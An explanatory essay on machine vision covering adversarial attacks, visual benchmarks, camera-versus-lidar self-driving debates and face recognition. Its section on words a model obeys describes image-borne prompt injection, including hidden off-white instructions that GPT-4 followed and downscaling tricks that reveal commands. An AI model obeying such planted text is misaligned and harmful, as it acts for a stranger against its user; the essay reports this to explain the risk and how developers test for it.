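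The group also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and found that some no longer matched their labels. In one example, people disagreed that an altered horse was a horse. The group estimated that this happens in about 10% of all altered pictures, so people's accuracy would level off near 90% too. The human study was small and the figure is rough. If it is right, about 10 of the 26 percentage points that the network lost came from pictures that no longer matched their labels, and the other 16 were real errors.

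Later in 2024, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.3% with a new idea rather than more data. They modified a trained network so that small variations in its internal features no longer had any effect. For deliberate attacks, the evidence so far mostly supports the view that the failures come from the method, since scale alone has improved reliability only a little and has required enormous resources.

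### Attacks on multimodal models

Many multimodal models contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for a language model to use. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, so an attack that works on CLIP can mislead the whole system. Earlier defences usually applied adversarial training to the encoder alone and kept its output close to the original encoder's, so that it would still work with the existing language model.

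Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped that restriction. They trained a model with about 7 billion weights around encoders that had already been adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned web pictures. When strong attacks altered the input pictures, its accuracy at answering questions about them was on average 11.7% higher than with the earlier defences. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone transferred less well.

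When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a standard model with an ordinary encoder, the model got worse on both altered and normal pictures. Randomly transforming each picture before the model receives it takes much less computation, and this defence raised an ordinary model's score from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in that test did not know about the transformations, and one who did might be able to design an attack that works despite them.

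### Words that a model obeys

Multimodal models can read words in images, which classifiers trained only on ImageNet cannot, and this creates a new kind of failure. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% probability. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, where a word in the picture is often a good clue to the caption.

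A model that follows instructions can also treat text in a picture as a command. In 2023 Riley Goodside, an engineer known for testing language models, made an image that looked blank but contained instructions in off-white text on a white background. They were not to describe the text and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop instead. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed them. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions when an AI product shrank them, as many products do automatically.

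The encoder has read the words correctly, but the model then treats a stranger's words as if they came from the user, so a more robust encoder would not solve this problem. This is especially risky for agents that operate computers, since nearly everything on a screen is text that somebody else wrote. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a product photograph to make a shopping agent buy something else.

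Developers now commonly test for this before they release such agents. They plant instructions in web pages and files and count how often the agent follows them. Better training and separate filters have lowered the rates considerably, but generally not to zero, and an attacker who can try many times is more likely to succeed. Published figures often combine text in pictures with ordinary text, so they do not show how much of the risk comes from pictures.

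### Tests that people find easy

Everyday errors need a different kind of test, and researchers published several in 2026. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from children's textbooks. Its 388 questions include matching an object to its shadow, following a line through a maze and counting stacked blocks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 85 realistic pictures that a person has to look over carefully, such as tangled ropes to trace from end to end.

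*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody stopped running after a bus. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,876 short questions on counting, reading, tracing lines and similar skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions, 316 of them with pictures, and measures whether models are right every time.

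The table gives the best result for a model working without tools when each test appeared:

| Test | Month in 2026 | Best model | Its score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | January | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| ActiveVision | July | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| HumanSightBench | November | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6%, counting a question as solved if one of three tries was right | Three people solved every question |
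| Humanity's First Exam | November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% on a single try | 90.8% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of their questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the average three-year-old but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Most of the other leading models did worse than the three-year-olds. The children all came from one school, so these age comparisons are only rough.

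The ActiveVision scores were the lowest. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people solved nearly all of them, taking about half a minute per item. The models undercounted more as the number of objects grew. When listing the points along a curve, they usually made a mistake within the first two steps. On items that involved finding differences between two panels, several models almost always reported none.

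Longer reasoning helped little. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost rose nearly a hundredfold. Letting models write and run their own image-processing code helped much more. With this ability, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, though it took about 14 minutes on each. Its code sometimes failed in ways that a person would notice at a glance. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the route through it.

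Newer models have made fast progress on some of these tests. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, 46.6%, which still leaves a large gap. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception, most often a missed visual cue or a misidentified person or object. They attributed another 41% to wrong guesses about what the scene did not show, and only 5% to faulty logic.

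### Right once and right every time

Humanity's First Exam has the highest scores because it measures something different. Its questions come in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names or layout. To pass a group, a model has to answer each question correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the groups, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly on 91.2% of single tries but passed only 63.0% of the groups, because passing a group requires 16 correct answers. Gemini 4 Neon was wrong on 3.2% of single tries. If those errors had been randomly distributed, it would have passed about 59% of the groups (0.968^16). It actually passed 85.8%, because its errors were concentrated on certain questions.

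Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounts 23%. These figures are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors, though a second model's total was almost the same. Perception errors were common partly because more than half of the questions had pictures, but extra reasoning hardly helped with those questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its pass rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on the maths and symbol groups, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the vision groups.

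The human score of 90.8% covers only the first question in each group, after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. They did not ask people to answer each question four times in four versions, so the study does not show that people are more consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra. On the larger set of candidate questions, however, people did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse.

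### Lost detail and lossy descriptions

The visual errors probably occur partly because the model never receives the detail it needs. Many systems shrink a large picture before encoding it. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 makes a three-pixel line narrower than one pixel, so it blends into its surroundings. The encoder then describes each small square of the image with a fixed-length list of numbers, which may not record exactly where an edge runs.

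*ResVision* (2026) provides good evidence for this explanation. The method resizes pictures in a way that preserves more detail and lets a model inspect parts of a picture without losing the surrounding context. These are its results on BabyVision, averaged over four models, next to the scores that Chen and colleagues reported for adults:

| Kind of question | Ordinary input | With ResVision | Adults |
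|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns | 64.1% | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Telling similar shapes apart | 42.3% | 78.1% | 92.3% |
| Spatial perception | 39.7% | 68.1% | 94.7% |
| Following lines and paths | 40.0% | 50.7% | 94.6% |

Over the whole test, this works out to a rise in the four models' average from about 44% to about 72%, well above the best score in January. Much of the gap on BabyVision therefore came from how models received and inspected pictures. The models improved least at following lines, which suggests that their errors on that task have another cause.

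Several researchers think that models reduce what they see to words too early. Chen and colleagues describe a puzzle in which three tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A model wrote out each route as a series of turns, such as left and then down, and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. A person can follow a curve without describing it. For this reason, ActiveVision uses pictures that are hard to describe in words. Twenty scattered dots form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, and no short summary can include them all.

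If words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. Chen and colleagues gave 280 adapted questions to three image generators. The best solved 18.3%, and none drew a correct route through any maze. Drawing the answers was not enough to fix the problem, but words may still be the main obstacle, because image generators differ from multimodal models in other ways.

Models answer some questions about pictures wrongly because they get a fact wrong, even though they recognise what is shown. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four fairly small open models on questions that required both recognising something and knowing a fact about it. One model correctly identified a pale tussock moth but said it came from the east coast of North America, when the species comes from Europe and Asia.

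### How the same model can score 99.9% and 53.6%

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on small coloured grids. The same model scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. A program can supply ARC-AGI-3's grids as exact numbers, so a model must work out unfamiliar rules to succeed but doesn't have to judge whether a car would fit into a parking space. High scores on such tests are real evidence of reasoning ability but weak evidence of how well a model sees.

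Scores also depend on how researchers choose questions. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and researchers then remove 900 of the ones it got right as too easy, it gets 50 of the remaining 100 right. Its score falls from 95% to 50% although its ability has not changed. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on counting in HumanSightBench and 82.7% in the September comparison by Rasheed and colleagues. Neither number measures how often the model miscounts in ordinary photographs.

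Strict marking lowers scores further. In ActiveVision, a model that counts 13 loops when there are 14 gets no credit, just like one that counts 3. Kelly and colleagues judged about 40% of the failures they examined to be near misses of this kind. A near miss is harmless for some uses, but a nurse counting swabs after an operation needs the exact number.

These choices don't explain the whole gap. Under the same strict marking, people solved 96.1% of ActiveVision. *MarrBench* (2026), which tests agents on classic vision problems, found that all ten of its models did worse on real photographs than on generated images. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 40.8 out of 100 on photographs and 72.4 on generated images. The tasks also differed between the two groups, so photographs may not be the only reason. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, the best model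 answered 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three tries, and models often went wrong even after inspecting an image at length.

### Signs that the gap is closing

There are some signs of progress. GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9% of the vision groups in Humanity's First Exam, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2%. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, where 1 is perfect.

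A rising score on a published test is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can train on similar questions. Chen and colleagues themselves collected 1,400 training examples in the style of BabyVision. A good score would be more convincing on pictures made after the model's release, without selecting for ones that models fail. People should answer questions about the same pictures under the same rules, including repeated tries. ActiveVision suits this well, because its programs can generate new tangles and mazes with known answers.

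Better performance at following lines would be the most informative improvement, because better input has helped least there. It would also be informative if counting errors stopped growing as scenes became more crowded. For deliberate attacks, the equivalent would be high accuracy on full-sized photographs even when the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

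## Are cameras and a learned driver enough for a car?

Nvidia's steering network of 2016 needed a human to take over about once every five minutes. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but their builders still disagree about whether a car can drive on cameras alone or also needs lidar and radar. They also disagree about whether a single network should learn the whole task of turning images into steering, or whether engineers should keep stages they can inspect.

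Lidar fires pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, there and back, from something 30 metres away. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures speed from the change in their frequency. A camera doesn't measure distance or speed, so a network has to work them out from the pictures.

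Whether cameras are enough is a separate question from whether a learned driver is enough. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, favours end-to-end learning but uses lidar. Tesla has chosen to use only cameras and a single network. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, want more kinds of sensor and more checks before they remove the driver.

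### Tesla's case

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a good enough network should be able to drive too. This is a good reason to think that driving by sight is possible, but not that today's cameras and networks are good enough. Even the best general-purpose models are still worse than people at visual recognition.

Musk's second argument is that extra sensors can make a car less safe. When radar and cameras disagree, the software has to decide which to use, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. That year Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, described a case in which a car ahead braked hard and the radar lost and regained it several times within seconds. The software treated the car as a new object each time it reappeared, while the camera network tracked it smoothly. To train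 that network, Tesla had collected a million ten-second clips from customers' cars, using 221 rules that its staff wrote to pick out difficult moments.

Few companies could collect clips on that scale. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, quotes a Tesla post claiming that the company's cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is about 206 million miles a day. Tesla concluded that its system could "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". But people were driving or supervising for nearly all of those miles. Those miles provide many examples of rare events and of how drivers handled them, but only weak evidence of how the system would do alone.

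One argument for a single network is that some driving decisions are hard to write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described a car that meets a large puddle on a narrow road. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which is normally dangerous but sensible when the road ahead is clear. An engineer would have to decide how heavily to penalize splashing through water and crossing the line, then do the same for thousands of other situations. A network can learn the trade-off from people who have made it. As in the banana problem, a fixed stage that passes only a list of objects to the next may also leave out something the next one needs, such as whether the birds on the road are walking or have settled there.

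### Waymo's and Mobileye's case

The objection to relying on cameras alone is that learning cannot recover what a camera did not record. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures shape and distance, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. The company also uses detailed maps, which it treats as one more input. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that visibility in the company's tests was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed, but he gave no figures.

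Mobileye's argument is about proof as well as sight. The company sells camera-only systems for cars with a driver. For driverless cars, it wants one subsystem that can drive on cameras and a second that can drive on radar and lidar. Suppose each misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle about once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours

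A company could not easily test a single system long enough to confirm a rate that low, but it can test each subsystem for tens of thousands of hours and multiply the rates.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. If just 1% of each subsystem's misses have a shared cause, such as very heavy rain, those alone will produce a joint miss every million hours, a hundred times as often as if the subsystems failed independently. Using two subsystems also raises Musk's question about disagreement again. A car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles, but it will brake for the false alarms of both, and needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

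On the second question, Waymo objects that when a network turns pixels directly into steering, it is hard to find out why it acted as it did. Waymo therefore runs a separate system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Retraining one large network to fix one behaviour may also spoil another. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, which is critical of Tesla, describes Tesla's updates as often two steps forward and one step back.

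### How much data would a single network need?

In 2016, Mobileye's technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, made a mathematical case against end-to-end training. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, they described tasks for which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training separate parts with meaningful outputs, such as "there is a pedestrian here".

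Suppose the right action at a junction depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is green and whether somebody is crossing. That makes about a million combinations, as in Prach and Lampert's constructed task. A network that learns only from the final action, and can assume nothing about how the facts combine, needs examples of most of them. Engineers who label the facts can instead train 20 detectors and write the rule that combines them. A child on a bicycle, low sun and a broken traffic light may occur together once in many millions of miles, but each is common enough on its own to supply plenty of training pictures. The difference between the two approaches matters most when a system has to be right almost every time, because by then the remaining errors come mostly from rare combinations.

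The following year, Shalev-Shwartz and other colleagues tested networks on a task of this kind. The networks received several pictures at once, each showing a slanted line, and had to determine whether the number of lines leaning one way was odd or even. With three pictures, a network trained only on the final answer did hardly better than guessing. A network that also received a label for each line learned the task quickly.

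Odd-or-even is about the hardest rule the experiment could have used, because changing any one line reverses the answer. Driving is usually easier because most hazards call for the same response, slowing down, so a network that has learned to slow for cyclists and for glare has a reasonable chance of slowing for both together. The argument proves that end-to-end training *can* need an impossible amount of data, but only road tests can show whether driving is such a task. The experiment also suggests a compromise, which is to train the whole network together and give it the intermediate labels too.

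Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model in which two parts interpret the scene. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower part, built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A shared decoder predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, and backpropagation adjusts all the parts together. The model also produces a list of objects, their properties and the layout of the road, which a separate safety system can check. Because the full model is too big to run in a car, Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

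In 2026 the company wrote that this approach "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant", a view close to Sutton's. Elluswamy has said that a network trained from pixels to steering can still produce intermediate outputs for engineers to inspect. So the two sides now mostly agree about end-to-end training, but they disagree about sensors, maps and whether an independent system should be able to overrule the network. Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard, although, as Axios points out, the standards he recommends would also protect his company's head start.

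### The Tempe crash: lidar, radar and a lost path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed its last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

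| Seconds before impact | How the system interpreted Herzberg |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her: a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her: "other", not moving |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between a vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle moving into the car's path |

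The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, as the summary *Blind Spot* also explains. A program needs at least two positions to calculate a speed. If somebody is 6 metres from the car's lane and a second later is 4.6 metres from it, they are walking at 1.4 metres a second and will reach it in a little over three seconds. If the label changes in between, the program has only the second position and must rely on an assumption about how the object will move. Uber's software treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the investigators' report, quoted in WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

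The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay emergency action by one second because false alarms had been causing needless braking. At 44 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, which it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds, so it was already too late to stop. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, but immediate hard braking could have cut that speed to below 20.

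The safety driver, whose job was to prevent such a collision, was watching a video on a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's management of safety. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

The Tempe crash is strong evidence that extra sensors are not enough. It also weakens the case for hand-built stages, since people wrote the rule that discarded her path, the assumption about pedestrians and the delay. A network trained to predict movement from everything it had recorded might not have discarded her path. But investigators could identify the faulty rules only because the system had separate stages and logged their readable outputs. They might have learned much less if a single network had made the same mistake.

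### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. Despite the name, drivers using FSD in their own cars have to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

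On 18 March 2026, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is looking at six more incidents that may be related. The analysis focuses on the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this part missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

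Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA requested every internal message, test record and safety assessment connected with "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had earlier handed over. The agency thinks the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision. It also asked what role each sensor had played from 2020 to 2026, how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and what tests Tesla had run in poor visibility before and after it dropped radar. It asked, too, about Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the warning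 for degraded vision from red to yellow and remove its chime.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". The agency had announced no outcome by early December 2026.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't show whether FSD crashes more often than people do in glare or fog, because nobody has published how many miles it drives in those conditions or how often people crash in them. The findings support a narrower criticism of using cameras alone, which is that glare can blind the cameras and also prevent the software from noticing. Glare wouldn't have affected radar, which could have provided a second measurement of the vehicle ahead. Given what happened in Tempe, though, Tesla's software might not have used that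 measurement well.

### What the recalls were for

Safety recalls are another way to tell errors in perception from errors in decision-making, because a company has to tell the regulator what went wrong. In several recalls of cars with lidar, radar and cameras, the car had detected the objects involved. The remedy in a safety recall of this kind is usually new software.

In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software mispredicted the pickup's path. Later that year the company recalled 672 cars after one drove into a telephone pole in an alley. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", underestimating the harm from hitting it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars that might slow down for floodwater on a faster road but still drive into it.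 The first fault was in prediction, and the other two seem to lie mainly in the decision to keep going.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas that also involved a prediction error. Its software had expected a car coming out of a driveway to continue into the road, but the car stopped. A second recall that month followed something closer to a perception failure. A person on an electric scooter had hit a Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fallen beside it, and the vehicle then started to move. The new software tracked people very close to the vehicle better and made the vehicle less likely to move when somebody might be there.

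These cases fit the idea that prediction and judgement are the main difficulty once a car has good sensors. They can't show that cameras alone would do as well, since a camera-only car might have made other errors as well as these. The explanations of these cases also come from the companies themselves.

### Crash rates and their comparison groups

The largest published record is Waymo's, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers pay for, in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These are the rates:

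| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | Waymo |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | IIHS |

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. The human figures cover ordinary streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo could not match the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is suited to judging what happens when Waymo joins the traffic, but not whether Waymo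 drives more safely than a sober, attentive person.

The independent study covers only about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The rate for all crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. So the low crash rate doesn't seem to come from timid driving that causes other cars to hit Waymo's from behind.

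These results are good evidence that a car with several sensors, large learned models and a separate safety check can drive more safely than the average person in the places where Waymo operates. They don't show how much each of those parts contributed, or how much was due to the maps and the choice of cities.

Comparable figures for Tesla don't exist. The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and the others did not volunteer their mileage. In July 2026 Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with no "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Waymo's figures, human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's service began, have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 per 380,000 miles (0.38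 × 3.25). If crashes happen at random at that rate, an average driver would have a 29% chance of having none (e^−1.2). So even if "notable" covers every injury, an average driver could have matched Tesla's record at that point with a little luck.

Tesla also publishes crash rates for cars that use FSD under supervision, and these look far better than human drivers' rates. They measure the driver and the software together. They also depend on where drivers switch the system on, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to the regulator in June that the company's statistics appeared misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation.

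A critic who writes as Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 414 non-highway crashes from January to September 2026 in which an airbag opened while Tesla's driver assistance was in use, 186% more than a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven, but even if they have, that would not show how FSD compares with people driving on the same streets. Outsiders also can't easily investigate individual crashes because the public federal records are heavily redacted, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, about three deaths that came to light in November.

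### A fair test

The relevant comparison is between unsupervised cars on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. Austin could provide one. Tesla began commercial service there on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's in one week that autumn, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally.

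Ten million miles each would be enough for a first answer. Over that distance, there would be about 33 injury crashes at the human rate for Austin and about 5 at Waymo's rate there, a difference that chance could hardly explain. Human drivers in Austin cause fewer than two serious-injury crashes in ten million miles, so a useful comparison of those would need at least a hundred million miles.

Safety in bad visibility has to be measured separately. If 2% of driving takes place in glare, fog or dust, ten million miles include only 200,000 in those conditions. Even human drivers, at their ordinary rate, would have only about one injury crash in that distance. A camera-only car could therefore do well overall and still be dangerous in fog, or stay safe by refusing to drive in it. A regulator would have to record how often each service stops for the weather, and could test the cars on a closed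 track with artificial fog and low sun.

Even a clear result in Austin would compare two companies rather than two kinds of sensor. To isolate the sensors, engineers could retrain the software to use only cameras, replay the same drives without lidar or radar, and count the hazards it misses or detects too late. Waymo says it has run such tests, and Tesla may have records from before and after it removed radar. Publishing those results and records would probably do more to settle the argument about cameras than another hundred million miles of driving.

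## Does better accuracy make face recognition and target recognition acceptable?

Some people object more to face recognition and target recognition as they become more accurate, whereas everyone in the argument over lidar wants cars to detect as many pedestrians as possible. For critics who worry about errors, such as jailing an innocent person or a drone mistaking a bus for an army truck, better networks would remove most of the problem. Others are more afraid of a system that works, because it could let a government follow anyone through a city or let an army leave decisions about killing to a program. Many critics have both concerns, although reducing errors can make the second problem worse.

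### From a face to a list of numbers

Face recognisers turn each face into a list of numbers and compare the lists, much as the 2012 network's 4,096 numbers could be used to find similar pictures of elephants. A police force adds new people to its database every day and can't retrain a network for each of them, as it would have to with an ImageNet network, which sorts images into a fixed list of categories.

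*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presented a face recognition system built at Facebook. The system fits each photograph to a 3D model of a face and warps it so that the person seems to look straight ahead. A nine-layer network with more than 120 million weights then computes a description of the warped image. Several of its layers learn a separate filter for each position instead of reusing one filter everywhere, as convolution does. This makes sense because the warping puts features such as the left eye in the same place in every image.

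Taigman and colleagues trained the DeepFace network on four million pictures of more than 4,000 people. They tested whether it could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, mostly of well-known people. DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time and made over a quarter fewer errors than the best earlier system. People score about 97.5% on closely cropped versions of the same pictures.

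A year later Florian Schroff and colleagues at Google described a more direct method in *FaceNet* (2015). DeepFace had learned to sort its training pictures by name, and the numbers for comparing faces came from one of its late layers. FaceNet trained the numbers themselves, 128 for each face, so that the distance between two lists would measure how likely the faces were to belong to different people. Training uses three pictures at a time: A and B show one person and C shows somebody else. The error is

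max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + 0.2)

where d is the squared distance between two lists. Suppose d(A, B) is 0.9 and d(A, C) is 0.8, so the stranger is closer to A than A's own second picture is. The error is 0.3, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to pull A and B together and push C away. Once the distances are 0.5 and 1.2, the sum is negative and the error is zero. The 0.2 is a margin, so that a stranger has to be clearly further away.

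Google trained FaceNet on at least 100 million pictures of about 8 million people. FaceNet needed no 3D model and was 98.87% accurate with simple cropping, or 99.63% with an extra alignment step. After training, it can compare people who were not in its training data. It converts each face to a list of numbers and calls two faces a match if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. A higher threshold misses fewer true matches but wrongly matches more pictures of different people.

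### Why a large database multiplies false matches

An error rate that seems small when comparing two photographs can make a database search useless. A program that wrongly matched 2% of strangers would return about 200,000 false matches when comparing one face with a database of 10 million.

Good modern systems are far stricter. Suppose the threshold lets through one stranger in a million. For a database of N people that does not include the person in the picture, the expected number of false matches is N / 1,000,000, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999999^N, if the comparisons are independent:

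| Faces in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unlocking a phone) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured this effect in 2023 on the live system that London's police use. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, the system raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 60,000. With 10,000 faces, the rate was about one in 6,000. At that setting it recognised 89% of the people who were on the list.

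An operator can make the threshold stricter as the database grows, but the software will then miss more true matches. Detectives often use no threshold and ask for a ranked list of the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, the software still returns a list, and everyone on it is innocent, however well the software ranks faces.

### What the standard tests measure

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. Its April 2014 report used a database of 1.6 million people, and the 2018 update used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. Over those four years, the share of searches that failed to find the right person fell from about 4% to 0.2%. Algorithms from at least 28 developers beat the best one from late 2013, and NIST attributed the improvement to deep convolutional networks.

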